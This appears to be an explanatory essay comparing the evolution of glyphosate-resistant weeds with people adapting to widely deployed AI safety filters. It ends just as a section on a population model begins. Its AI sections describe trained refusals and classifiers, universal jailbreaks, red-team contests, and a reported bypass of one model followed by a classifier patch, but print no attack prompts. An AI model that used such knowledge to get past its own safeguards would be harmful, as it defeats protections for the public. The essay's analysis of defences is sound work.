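# Glyphosate resistance in weeds as a precedent for adversaries adapting to one widely deployed AI safety filter

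## What do a weedkiller and an AI safety filter have in common?

Glyphosate is the world's most used weedkiller. Since it went on sale in 1974, farmers have sprayed it on so much land, so often, and so frequently without other weedkillers that weeds able to survive it have spread through fields where they were once extremely rare. An AI safety filter is anything that stops an AI system from giving harmful answers, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A few companies run the most heavily used AI systems, and each system's filter handles requests from a very large number of people, some of whom try to get past it. In both cases, one defence acts on a large, varied population and leaves behind whatever it fails to stop. It is less clear how far the likeness goes beyond that because, unlike weeds, people can plan and talk to each other.

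### How glyphosate kills

Herbicides differ in their mode of action, the biological process by which they kill. Glyphosate blocks an enzyme called EPSPS, which plants need to make phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan, three of the amino acids that proteins are built from. As Alcántara‐de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thirty years of glyphosate‐resistant crops and weeds*, EPSPS normally joins two small molecules, one of which is called PEP. Glyphosate resembles PEP closely enough to take its place on the enzyme, which stops the reaction. The plant then runs short of the three amino acids and the many other substances it builds from them, and it dies. Animals do not have the enzyme.

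Glyphosate is also systemic, meaning it enters through the leaves and travels inside the plant to the growing tips and roots. A plant can survive if its EPSPS enzyme has a slightly different shape that glyphosate fits badly, if it makes far more of the enzyme than the spray can block, or if it keeps the chemical from reaching the enzyme.

No farm crop tolerates glyphosate naturally, so for two decades crop farmers used it mainly to clear fields before planting. In 1983, according to WashU (Washington University in St. Louis), scientists found a soil bacterium living in the waste stream of a glyphosate factory in Louisiana. Its version of EPSPS kept working in the presence of the herbicide. They moved the gene for it into soybeans and later into cotton, maize and other plants. The first glyphosate-resistant crops went on sale in 1996. Farmers could now spray the whole field after the crop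 had come up and kill only the weeds. They no longer needed to plough to destroy weeds, which saved fuel and topsoil, and many gave up their older herbicides.

### What a sprayed field selects

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common because their carriers survive and breed more than others do. This can be seen in a sprayed field within a few seasons. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a million weed seedlings come up and ten carry an inherited trait that lets them survive glyphosate. The spray kills 99% of the ordinary weeds and none of the resistant ones. About 10,000 ordinary weeds survive because the nozzle missed them or other leaves sheltered them. The trait is now about a hundred times as common as it was before spraying, although no individual plant has changed. If the survivors' seed produces another million seedlings next spring, about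 a thousand of them will carry the trait.

| Spray | Resistant seedlings beforehand | Share of all weeds killed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 99% |
| Second | about 1,000 | 98.9% |
| Third | about 91,000 | 90% |
| Fourth | about 909,000 | 9% |

Each spray multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary plants by the ratio of their survival rates, which in the table is 100% divided by 1%, or 100. This multiplier is one measure of selection pressure, or how strongly a treatment favours the variants that survive it. A herbicide that killed only half of the ordinary weeds would have a multiplier of 2, and resistant plants would become the majority after 17 sprays instead of three. So a very effective treatment can stop working sooner than a weak one. The farmer also gets little warning, because the second spray works almost as well as the first.

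Weed scientists use the word resistance for an inherited ability to survive and reproduce after a dose of herbicide that normally kills the species. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues count 62 weed species that have evolved resistance to glyphosate. A resistance trait may carry a fitness cost, meaning its carriers grow less or produce less seed when the herbicide is absent. If it does, the trait becomes rarer when spraying stops. Unsprayed land nearby can act as a refuge, where susceptible weeds keep breeding and their pollen and seed spread back into the field. Resistance can also develop gradually. In creeping resistance, several traits that each give weak protection accumulate in the same plants over generations until the protection is strong.

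Farmers can mix herbicides that have different modes of action or rotate between them, so that a plant that can survive one still has to survive another.

### Two kinds of safety filter

Widely used chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Without some restraint, a model that can help a chemistry student can also help a poisoner. Developers can build one restraint into the model itself by training it further, after the main training, to decline certain requests. Anthropic trains its Claude models this way to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons.

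The other restraint is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads a prompt, an answer or both and decides whether to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic starts with a written list of principles stating which kinds of content are allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and which are not, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then generates many example prompts and answers of both kinds, some of them in other languages or in the style of known attacks, and the classifiers learn from these examples. The original design had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing, because an answer can look innocent without the question. To save money, the later designs in that paper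 run a cheap classifier on every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier.

A classifier can miss harmful content (a false negative) or block harmless content (a false positive). In this respect it has a harder job than glyphosate, which never had to tell crop from weed because engineers had made the crop resistant to it. A classifier has to separate a vaccine researcher's question from a weapon maker's, and the wording may be identical. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic blocked a wide band of requests that were probably harmless and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later Anthropic rewrote the principles for biology and retrained the classifier, which cut such diversions by about 85% in its tests.

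Developers now stack these defences, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. They place safeguards in training, at the point of use and in later monitoring, so that one may catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection of misuse for its own model. The layers can differ greatly in strength. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 machine-written attacks on a 2024 Claude model, trained refusal alone stopped 14%, and refusal with classifiers stopped more than 95%.

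### Bypasses and the people who look for them

A bypass, which the literature calls a jailbreak, is a way of prompting that gets an answer the filter was meant to stop. Many bypasses unlock only one particular behaviour. A universal bypass is a single prompting strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field, which is close to the definition Cunningham and colleagues use. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies distinguishes it from a one-off toxic output because a universal bypass can help a user through a harmful project that takes many exchanges.

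Testers set different thresholds for calling a bypass universal, which matters when comparing their results. In its first public contest, Anthropic counted a bypass as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies the term to techniques that work across a range of harmful request categories. The institute found one in every system it tested.

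That contest is an example of red-teaming, an authorised attempt to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, but nobody found one. Red-teaming produces measurements that a field trial of a herbicide would not. Cunningham and colleagues count the serious bypasses found per thousand attempts and the hours each one took to find. A third useful measure is how long a bypass keeps working after it is discovered. Researchers also test for transfer, which is how well a bypass found on one system works on another.

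### The comparison as an argument

The idea that attackers adapt to filters is an old one in computer security. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes an arms race in which the designer of a system and its attacker each respond to the other's last move, with spam filters as an example. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) applies the same picture to refusal training in language models. Nobody seems to have worked out the herbicide version in print, so it has the standing of a conjecture. It does add something. An arms race explains a filter's decline by the ingenuity of its opponents. The herbicide case puts the weight on scale and sameness, and weeds managed it with no ingenuity at all. In general form the argument runs:

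1. One defence meets nearly the whole population.
2. The population varies, and a few variants can get through.
3. What gets through multiplies.
4. So the defence loses effect unless it changes.

Glyphosate acts on a population of weeds, and the best counterpart for a safety filter is a population of ways of asking, because a user who is refused can ask again differently. All of the premises need some adjustment after this substitution, and some may no longer hold.

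Like glyphosate, an AI safety filter can be deployed very widely. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But rival companies run different filters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated that the cost to an attacker of reliably bypassing four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Even within one product, the filter may not be the same for everyone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. Unlike a weed, which cannot move to a field with a weaker herbicide, a person can take a question to a model with a weaker filter, and that may reduce the pressure on the stronger one.

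The second premise looks the safest. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against bypasses. But resistant weeds and filter bypasses arise differently. In the example field, the ten resistant plants were there before the farmer arrived, and the spray only separated them from the rest. With a filter, people can deliberately invent new bypasses after seeing a refusal. If anything, this would make a filter fail sooner than a herbicide, but it also makes failure depend on how much effort people think the answer is worth.

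It is less certain that bypasses multiply as resistant weeds do. A surviving weed sets seed on its own, but a prompt that works spreads only if somebody reuses it, publishes it or sells it. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for bypasses in cybersecurity that takes this into account. One of its four measures, discoverability, gives the highest score to a technique that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, which may never spread. Some bypasses also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This is a little like a fitness cost, except that a plant is at a disadvantage when the herbicide is absent, while the user gets worse answers while getting past the filter.

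A developer can retrain a classifier, whereas glyphosate is always the same molecule. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a bypass of Fable 5, and the American government restricted access to the model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the seriousness of the flaw is still contested. By the end of the month, three weeks after the model's release, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also produced more false positives in routine coding work. No herbicide maker can change a product that quickly. It is less clear whether this was the right kind of change. *Wild Patterns* distinguishes reactive defence, which learns from past attacks, from proactive defence, and a patch for a reported bypass is reactive. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* argues that such patches fit the particular attack and may leave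 the model open to many similar ones, much as removing one resistant plant leaves its relatives in the field.

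## How did weeds become resistant to glyphosate when experts thought it unlikely?

For 22 years after glyphosate went on sale, nobody reported a weed that had evolved resistance to it, though people sprayed it in orchards, along roads and railways, and on fields before planting. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues point out that this record was one reason companies chose glyphosate when engineering herbicide-tolerant crops. In 1996 researchers in Australia reported a resistant grass. The next year, four scientists at Monsanto, the company that had discovered glyphosate's effect on plants, published a paper explaining why resistance was unlikely to evolve.

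### How glyphosate use grew

American farmers adopted glyphosate-resistant crops quickly. Shaner (2000), in *The impact of glyphosate-tolerant crops on the use of other herbicides*, expected resistant soybeans to cover 60–80% of US soybean land by 2001, citing low cost, simplicity and the wide range of weeds that glyphosate kills. The share was above 80% in every year from 2003, according to Spaunhorst, Nie and colleagues (2019) in *Confirmation of herbicide resistance mutations Trp574Leu, ΔG210, and EPSPS gene amplification*. By 2015 it was around 90% for soybeans, cotton and maize. In Argentina, the share for soybeans passed 90% by 2000, four years after farmers first planted resistant varieties. Brazilian farmers grew resistant soybeans illegally from 2000 until the government allowed them in 2003, and the share there passed 90% by 2014.

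The worldwide area of glyphosate-resistant crops is harder to state. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues give 1.7 million hectares in 1996, 179 million in 2014 and 209.8 million in 2024, but the chart behind these numbers covers crops engineered for any trait. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, counts 1.66 million hectares in 1996 and 205.4 million in 2024 for all engineered crops, including those that only resist insects. So the 2014 and 2024 figures from Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues almost certainly overstate the glyphosate-resistant area. The error may be modest, since most engineered crops resist glyphosate, often alongside other traits.

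Monsanto's patent on glyphosate expired in 2000, other manufacturers entered the market, and the price fell. By 2014 the world used about 747,000 tonnes a year, roughly 18% of all pesticides by weight. In 2018 farmers applied it to an estimated 477 million hectares, a quarter of all planted land. Chemical companies searched less for new herbicides because glyphosate had taken so much of the market. American use levelled off in 2011 but had not fallen by 2019, the last year for which the government has published figures.

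Australian researchers reported the first glyphosate-resistant weed, rigid ryegrass, in 1996. Its resistance arose without engineered crops, and *Evolution of Glyphosate-Resistant Weeds* (Baek, Bobadilla and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a clear product of older ways of using the herbicide. Resistant goosegrass followed in Malaysia in 1997 and resistant horseweed in Delaware in 2000. Horseweed was the first weed to develop resistance in glyphosate-resistant soybeans, according to Iowa State University Extension's *Status and concerns for glyphosate resistance*.

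The more serious trouble for American farmers began around 2005 with two pigweeds, Palmer amaranth and waterhemp, among the worst weeds of cotton and soybeans. Hung (2025) writes in *Palmer amaranth's arsenal* that Palmer amaranth grows fast, produces enormous amounts of seed and can cut the yield of some crops by up to 90%. The first confirmed glyphosate-resistant population in the United States came from Macon County, Georgia, in 2004. Spaunhorst and colleagues report that five times the usual dose gave only 46% control in Georgia four weeks after spraying.

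### Why Monsanto's scientists expected no resistance

Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues argued in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (1997) that weeds were unlikely to become resistant. All four worked for Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup and had an interest in the answer, but the opinion was also common outside the company. Green Left, an Australian newspaper, reported in *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* (1997) that many experts dismissed precautions against resistance as unnecessary. The same article described a dissenting review by Jonathan Gressel, who had examined the available data and found fewer obstacles to resistance than people supposed.

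Bradshaw and colleagues relied partly on glyphosate's record of long and extensive use, which they wrote had produced "no verified instances" of weeds evolving resistance in the field. Their reference list includes a 1996 conference paper called *Glyphosate resistance in annual ryegrass*, so presumably they did not regard that case as verified. Over the years this record covers, crop farmers used glyphosate mainly before planting. Waterhemp germinates rather late in the season and grows mostly in crop fields, so its seedlings had probably been exposed to little glyphosate before 1996. Twenty-two years without a verified case were therefore weak evidence about weeds like waterhemp. Similarly, the result of Anthropic's bypass contest is good evidence about the people who took part and the prizes on offer, but much weaker evidence about what far more people will find over years.

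Experts also thought resistance unlikely because few plant species tolerate glyphosate naturally, which suggested that tolerance is hard for a plant to achieve. Field bindweed is one of the exceptions. Its tolerance varies, and researchers later traced part of that tolerance to extra copies of the gene for EPSPS. Palmer amaranth also evolved resistance through extra copies of this gene. Baek and colleagues suggest that naturally tolerant plants may show which forms of resistance weeds will evolve next, both to glyphosate and to other herbicides.

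Resistance genes also seemed too rare to matter. Early estimates put the frequency of resistant versions of the EPSPS gene at about one in 20 million. Suppose for simplicity that one plant in 20 million carries such a gene and that one weed seedling comes up on every square metre. There would then be one resistant plant per 2,000 hectares, the area of a few large farms, and about 240,000 on the 477 million hectares that farmers and others sprayed in 2018. The forecast would have failed even if the estimated frequency had been exactly right.

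An experiment that Jander and colleagues published in 2003 seemed to support the forecast that glyphosate resistance was unlikely. They induced mutations in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists use as a model, and looked for resistant individuals. Resistance to chlorsulfuron and imazethapyr, two herbicides that block an enzyme called ALS, appeared in about 3 plants per 100,000, but resistance to glyphosate did not appear. By then, weeds on three continents had already evolved glyphosate resistance. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues call it naïve to treat one species as representative of all weeds. They add that the experiment compared how readily single mutations arise in the target enzymes, so it could not measure the chance of a plant surviving in some other way, or by accumulating several weak traits over generations.

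Even so, the experiment ranked the herbicides correctly. Weed scientists have recorded resistance to ALS-blocking herbicides in 176 species and resistance to glyphosate in 62. Glyphosate resistance has evolved at a low to moderate rate relative to the enormous area treated. Baek and colleagues make the same allowance for the 1997 paper. Resistance to glyphosate does seem to arise less often than resistance to other herbicides, and perhaps nobody, including Monsanto's scientists, foresaw how much glyphosate farmers would soon spray. These comparisons don't show how much of the resistance came from the amount sprayed and how much from the lack of other herbicides used with it.

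Bradshaw and colleagues also pointed out that glyphosate does not stay active in soil. It binds tightly to soil particles, so it affects only the weeds present on the day of spraying. Seedlings that come up a week later escape and keep susceptible plants in the population. The argument was sound while farmers sprayed once and then planted. After 1996 they could spray again whenever weeds appeared among the crop, which killed many of the late seedlings that used to escape.

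The experts also thought that plants had little ability to break glyphosate down, that a changed EPSPS enzyme would probably harm the weed, and that the complicated steps engineers had used to make crops resistant were unlikely to occur in nature. Each of these arguments was at least partly true, but weeds still evolved resistance.

### Keeping glyphosate away from the enzyme

Most weeds that resist herbicides by breaking them down use enzymes from a few large families, and these enzymes generally do not act on glyphosate. But a plant can also survive a herbicide by keeping it away from its target. Glyphosate has to pass through the waxy surface of the leaf, enter living cells, travel through the plant's vessels to the growing tips and finally reach its target enzyme, EPSPS, inside small compartments of the cell such as chloroplasts. Weeds have evolved ways to hinder it at most of these steps.

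Resistant and susceptible weeds differ little in how much glyphosate their leaves absorb. In *Chloris elata*, a grass from Brazil, susceptible plants absorbed 12% more of the applied glyphosate than resistant ones. The susceptible plants then moved 36% of what they absorbed out of the treated leaf, while the resistant plants moved 27%. Other resistant weeds restrict this movement more. When researchers in Argentina applied radioactively labelled glyphosate to johnsongrass, 26–29% of it reached the growing tissue of roots and stems in susceptible plants, but only 9–11% did in resistant plants.

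Researchers found that resistant horseweed moves most of the glyphosate it absorbs into its vacuoles, the sealed compartments that fill most of a plant cell and store salts and waste. The fluid in a vacuole differs in acidity from the rest of the cell, which slightly changes glyphosate's magnetic resonance signal, so the researchers could measure how much was inside and how much outside. Four hours after treatment, up to 85% of the glyphosate in resistant plants was in the vacuoles, compared with 15% in susceptible plants. Glyphosate held there can't reach EPSPS or travel to the growing tips. The proteins that pump it in appear to be ABC transporters, which are less active in the cold, so a farmer may be able to kill some resistant plants by spraying on a cool day.

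Junglerice, a grass weed of warm climates, has a related defence. One resistant population makes large amounts of an ABC transporter, a protein in the cell's outer membrane that pumps glyphosate back out. When researchers put the gene for this pump into rice, the rice cells also expelled more glyphosate. A similar pump protects some human tumours from chemotherapy.

Some giant ragweed survives glyphosate by losing its sprayed leaves before they can pass the herbicide to the rest of the plant. Glyphosate normally kills over days, as the plant runs out of amino acids. In this ragweed, the older leaves that catch the spray are dead within six hours and fall off within a day, and the plant regrows from its buds. Weed scientists call this the phoenix phenomenon and do not fully understand it. Supplying the plant with two of the missing amino acids can stop the reaction, so the trigger probably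 involves the blocking of EPSPS.

A few weeds may also break glyphosate down. In 2019 Pan and colleagues reported that a resistant population of junglerice in Australia made unusually large amounts of an enzyme that converts glyphosate into less harmful substances, and that rice with the same gene survived the herbicide. McElroy and Hall then re-examined the population and found that it also had a mutation in EPSPS, so it is unclear how much of the resistance comes from breakdown. Later experiments that silenced or altered genes of this type have strengthened the case for breakdown. Still, breakdown remains rare, and this part of the forecast has held up fairly well, possibly because plants need these enzymes for other functions that would suffer if the enzymes changed.

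### Making more of the enzyme

Weed scientists studying Palmer amaranth from Georgia checked whether its EPSPS enzyme had changed shape. *Gene amplification confers glyphosate resistance in Amaranthus palmeri* (Gaines and colleagues, 2010) reports that glyphosate inhibited the enzyme from resistant and susceptible plants equally. The resistant plants were evidently surviving with an ordinary, vulnerable enzyme, so the researchers counted copies of the gene that encodes it. Some of the Georgia plants had 100 or more. The extra copies produce so much EPSPS that a plant can lose a great deal of it to the herbicide and still have enough to live on.

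Nobody had seen a weed become resistant to any herbicide by making extra copies of a gene before. But Bradshaw and colleagues cite work from the early 1990s in which carrot and tobacco cells, grown in culture with glyphosate, had multiplied their genes for EPSPS, the enzyme that glyphosate blocks. Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that such intense selection was unlikely to be repeated under normal field conditions. Extra copies protect a plant without any change to the enzyme itself, whereas changes that make the enzyme less vulnerable to glyphosate tend to make it work less well. By 2021, Baek and colleagues could list ten weed species that had evolved resistance through extra copies of the gene.

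The number of gene copies a plant needs to resist glyphosate varies by species. Three can be enough in waterhemp and kochia, but Palmer amaranth needs far more. Studies in the United States found between 35 and 160 copies in Palmer amaranth, and *Analysis of multiple‐herbicide resistant Amaranthus palmeri populations from Spain* (2025) found 13 to 123. Resistance in this species rises steadily with the number of copies, and extrapolating that trend downwards suggests it disappears at about ten.

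The extra copies of the EPSPS gene in Palmer amaranth are on rings of DNA outside the chromosomes. Each ring carries EPSPS and 58 other genes. The rings attach to the chromosomes when a cell divides, but they do not divide evenly between the daughter cells, so one plant's offspring can differ widely in how many they have. Continued spraying keeps the numbers high by killing the plants with too few.

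### Changing the enzyme in small steps

Monsanto's scientists based their strongest argument on the chemistry of the enzyme that glyphosate blocks. Glyphosate closely resembles PEP, the molecule it displaces, so a change to the enzyme that keeps glyphosate out is likely to keep PEP out too, and a plant whose enzyme can't bind PEP would starve. They reasoned that strong resistance would require several simultaneous changes to the enzyme, each compensating for damage done by another, and that this was extremely unlikely.

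The enzyme's properties mostly supported the experts' view that resistance was unlikely. EPSPS is a chain of about 520 amino acids, and most of the changes that give resistance lie in one short stretch. The most common changes replace a single amino acid, the proline at position 106. This narrows the space where glyphosate binds without doing much harm to the enzyme, but it usually lets a plant survive only two or three times the normal lethal dose. A change at position 102 can give more protection but does more harm to the enzyme.

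The experts wrongly assumed that the changes had to arise together. Suppose, again using a round number, that each of two changes arises in one seedling in 100 million. Both will arise together in one seedling in 10 million billion, which a farmer can safely ignore. But if the first change alone lets a plant survive even some sprayings, repeated spraying will make its carriers more common. Once there are 100 million of them, one of their seedlings can be expected to have the second change as well. Resistance that builds up one change at a time like this is called creeping resistance.

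This route to resistance depends on weak resistance being useful, and in real fields it often is. Spray does not cover every plant evenly, so some weeds get a small dose even when the farmer sets the sprayer to a large one. Timing also matters, because hairy fleabane, a relative of horseweed, is six times more susceptible as a low rosette of leaves than when it flowers. For years the recommendations allowed farmers to spray at any stage of growth, so many sprayed late, when the recommended dose was in effect a low one.

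In 2019 *The Triple Amino Acid Substitution TAP-IVS in the EPSPS Gene*, by García, Palma-Bautista and colleagues, described a highly resistant population of smooth pigweed with three changes in the enzyme. Perotti and colleagues then compared the effects of these changes by testing the ordinary enzyme and versions with one, two and all three under identical conditions. The table gives their measurements, as Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues report them.

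| Changes to EPSPS | Glyphosate needed to halve its activity (micromolar) | Top speed (micromoles per minute per milligram) | Catalytic efficiency (per minute per millimolar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 91 | 38 |
| One | 97 | 62 | 73 |
| Two | 3,500 | 9 | 4 |
| Three | 6,500 | 5.7 | 11 |

The enzyme's top speed is how fast it works when it has all the raw material it can use, and its catalytic efficiency is how well it works when raw material is scarce. The first change makes the enzyme about 25 times harder to inhibit and improves its efficiency, but lowers its top speed by a third. The second makes it another 36 times harder to inhibit, but cuts its top speed to a tenth of the original. The third nearly doubles the resistance and restores some of the lost efficiency. With all three changes, the enzyme withstands about 1,700 times as much glyphosate as the original and runs at 6%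 of its speed.

These figures overstate the resistance a farmer would see. A whole plant with all three changes survives about 84 times the dose that affects an ordinary one, far less than 1,700 times. The figures also don't prove that pigweed acquired the changes in this order. Baek and colleagues point out that researchers found only the triple version in the resistant population. It might have existed before anyone sprayed, the intermediate plants might have died out as spraying continued, or the gene with all three changes might have come from somewhere else.

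Goosegrass provides better evidence that the changes arose in sequence. In one Malaysian population, Yu and colleagues found many plants with only the change at position 106 and many with changes at both 106 and 102, but found none with only the change at 102. We would expect this if the harmless change came first and the more damaging one was added later. The gain was also larger than in pigweed. *Contrasting plant ecological benefits endowed by naturally occurring EPSPS resistance mutations* reports that halving the activity of the goosegrass enzyme takes 87 micromolar of glyphosate with one change and about 53,000 with two.

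Resistance can also build up when different traits combine in one plant. Some Canadian fleabane (horseweed) has one trait related to EPSPS and another that acts elsewhere. When researchers separated the two by breeding, plants with only one trait were seven or nine times as resistant as ordinary plants, depending on the trait. Plants with both were 45 times as resistant, much more than the sum. Species that cross-pollinate freely, such as ryegrass and Palmer amaranth, constantly bring traits together. Goosegrass mostly pollinates itself, so its populations tend to evolve resistance in different ways. *Multiple Resistance Mechanisms Involved in Glyphosate Resistance in Eleusine indica* examined five resistant populations. One had a single change to EPSPS, one had a double change, and three had no change to EPSPS but had an EPSPS gene 22 to 54 times as active as normal.

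When glyphosate began to fail, many farmers first raised the dose. This seldom helped for long, because resistant weeds can often survive the highest rate the label permits, and heavy doses favour the plants with the strongest combinations of resistance traits.

### What resistance costs the weed

Bradshaw and colleagues expected a changed enzyme to reduce a weed's chances of survival. If resistance always made weeds much less fit, a farmer who stopped using glyphosate for a few years could expect susceptible plants to outcompete the resistant ones. Researchers have looked for this loss of fitness in several species, and their results vary widely.

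| Weed | Resistance trait | Cost without glyphosate |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer amaranth | Many extra EPSPS genes | None visible in the field |
| Waterhemp | Extra EPSPS genes | Lower weight, competes less well with its own kind |
| Perennial ryegrass | Extra EPSPS genes | Markedly less seed |
| Goosegrass | One change, proline to serine | None or negligible |
| Goosegrass | Two changes | Severe, but only with two copies of the gene |
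| Smooth pigweed | Three changes | None when grown alone, fewer flower heads in competition |

The result for Palmer amaranth is the most surprising, since a plant with a hundred extra copies of a gene has a lot more DNA to copy and protein to make. In waterhemp, the extra copies do seem to be a slight disadvantage. When Wu and colleagues grew a mixed population for several generations without glyphosate, the copies became only modestly less common. *Fitness of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* concludes that goosegrass with the single change is as fit as susceptible goosegrass. But in *Potential Role of EPSPS Mutations in the Resistance of Eleusine indica* (2023), goosegrass with a different change at the same position (106), to leucine instead of serine, set 20–60% fewer seeds than ordinary plants, as did goosegrass with the double change.

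Goosegrass plants inherit one copy of the EPSPS gene from each parent. Without glyphosate, plants with two copies of the double change grow and reproduce poorly, but plants with one copy do about as well as ordinary ones because their normal copy keeps amino acid production going. When sprayed, plants with one copy survive as well as those with two and produce more seed. A gene that harms plants with two copies can therefore persist at low levels in plants with one.

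The pigweed result shows why resistant plants should be tested in competition with others. Researchers who grew the triple mutant in separate pots would have found nothing wrong with it, because it fell behind only when it had to compete with ordinary pigweed for light and space, as weeds do in a field. Baek and colleagues also note a bias in the whole body of evidence. A trait that severely weakened plants would probably never become common enough for anyone to collect it, so the traits scientists study are those that do less harm. Stopping glyphosate may therefore reduce resistance in some weeds over a number of generations, but a farmer with Palmer amaranth should not count on it.

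### How many weeds are resistant

Most counts of resistant weeds come from the International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database, which collects reports from scientists around the world. By 26 September 2025 it listed 386 cases of resistance to glyphosate, in 62 species and 31 countries. Each case is a resistant species in a particular place, so one species can appear many times. Palmer amaranth accounts for 55 cases, and a dozen species make up 70% of the total. In 117 cases the weeds also resist at least one herbicide with another mode of action.

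From 1996 to 2003, about one new species joined the list of glyphosate-resistant weeds every two years. From 2004 to 2019, as glyphosate-resistant crops spread, about three joined each year. Since 2020 the rate has dropped to 1.2 a year. Reports of all cases, including repeats, peaked at 36 in 2010 and have fallen since 2018.

The slowdown in new resistant species during the last phase does not necessarily mean that the problem is easing. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues think it more likely that most of the weeds that have met glyphosate for decades and can evolve resistance have already done so. Baek and colleagues suggest that the other herbicides farmers usually add once one resistant weed has appeared in a field may kill the next species before it can become resistant too. Scientists also have less reason to report a case when it is no longer news. The database does not show which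 of these explanations matters most.

The database is also a poor guide to where the resistant weeds are. The United States has 49% of all cases, partly because farmers there use so much glyphosate, but also because it has many weed scientists and because the database counts each state separately. It also counts Canadian provinces and Australian states separately, but treats Brazil, China and Russia as one place each. Spain ranks sixth without growing any glyphosate-resistant crops, probably because a research group in Córdoba has studied the subject so thoroughly. In Mexico, one group documented most of the known cases, seven out of nine of them in citrus orchards. At least five species that scientists have described in print as resistant are missing from the database.

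Brazilian scientists usually report a weed only the first time it becomes resistant, so sourgrass, a tough perennial, has just two entries, even though national surveys have found more than 2,500 resistant populations of it. Embrapa, the state agricultural research corporation, estimates that resistant sourgrass spread from almost nothing in 2008 to 18.7 million hectares in 2025. It estimates that resistant weeds of all kinds now affect at least 26 million hectares, about 55% of the country's grain land, and that controlling them cost an extra $1.34 billion in 2025, excluding lost harvests. Farmers in Brazil and elsewhere continue to spray more glyphosate than any other herbicide because it still kills most other weeds in the field. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues expect its use to decline within the next ten years.

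## How much of the resistance was due to using one herbicide everywhere?

Farmers sprayed glyphosate on a large share of the weeds on farmland, they sprayed it repeatedly, and for some years many of them used nothing else against those weeds. Coverage, repetition and reliance can occur separately, though people often group them as "uniform use". For example, a herbicide can cover every hectare of a crop and still be one of four that the farmer applies, and an olive grower can depend completely on a herbicide that nobody else in the district uses. An AI filter might resemble glyphosate in only one of these respects, so it matters which of them caused the resistance.

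### Maize, soybeans and cotton

American farmers adopted glyphosate in all three of these crops, but they cut back their older herbicides only in soybeans and cotton. Kniss (2018), in *Genetically Engineered Herbicide-Resistant Crops and Herbicide-Resistant Weed Evolution in the United States*, traced the change using government surveys from 1990 to 2015. The paper measures herbicide use in area-treatments. One area-treatment is one herbicide applied once, at its average rate, over an area equal to the whole crop. Weight would be a poor measure because a kilogram of glyphosate treats roughly one hectare once, while a kilogram of imazethapyr treats more than ten.

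In the last surveys, cotton received 1.8 glyphosate treatments a year, soybeans 1.4 and maize 0.9. In maize, the use of other herbicides hardly changed as glyphosate use increased. Each additional glyphosate treatment was associated with 1.1 fewer treatments of other herbicides in soybeans and 0.6 fewer in cotton. By 2005, glyphosate made up 76% of all soybean treatments. Kniss also cites estimates by Livingston and colleagues that more than half of the soybean area received only glyphosate in 2006, compared with less than 15% of the maize area in both 2005 and 2010.

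Kniss measured herbicide diversity with a formula from information theory that ecologists use to count species. The diversity score is e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p and p is each mode of action's share of all treatments. If farmers use five modes of action equally, the score is 5. If glyphosate makes up 76% of treatments and six others make up 4% each, the score is only about 2.7, although farmers are using seven. Maize's score rose to 6.8 in 2005, a decade after engineered crops arrived. Cotton's score peaked at 7.6 in 1999 and fell to 6 by 2015, about the same as in 1990. Winter wheat, which has no engineered varieties on the market, had the least varied herbicides of all the crops Kniss studied.

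A national score can't show whether two herbicides were used on the same field, or whether both kill the weed that matters there. Still, if reliance on one herbicide was the main problem, resistant weeds should have turned up more often in soybeans than in maize, and they did. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues count 557 combinations of a resistant weed and a place where it grows, such as a crop, an orchard or a roadside. Soybeans account for 176 and maize for 87. Some agronomists might not put much weight on this comparison, because many American farmers alternate the two crops on the same land, so the weeds in a maize field may have become resistant under soybeans the year before.

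That last caution is an inference from common crop rotations, and no named agronomist has raised it. Because of it, the comparison between the two crops is only weak support for blaming the resistance on reliance on one herbicide.

South American farmers sprayed glyphosate most often. *Farming without Glyphosate?* (2020) reports that farmers in Brazil often sprayed glyphosate-resistant soybeans at least three to five times a year, using no other herbicide. All eight glyphosate-resistant weeds then known in Brazil had evolved in fields of those soybeans. Coverage, repetition and reliance on glyphosate all rose together there, so we can't tell from Brazil which mattered most.

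### A simple model of selection

In 1978 Lee Segel and Jonathan Gressel, who later disagreed with the optimistic forecasts about glyphosate, built a simple population model to find out what determines how fast resistance evolves. A simplified model of the same kind can vary coverage while holding everything else constant.

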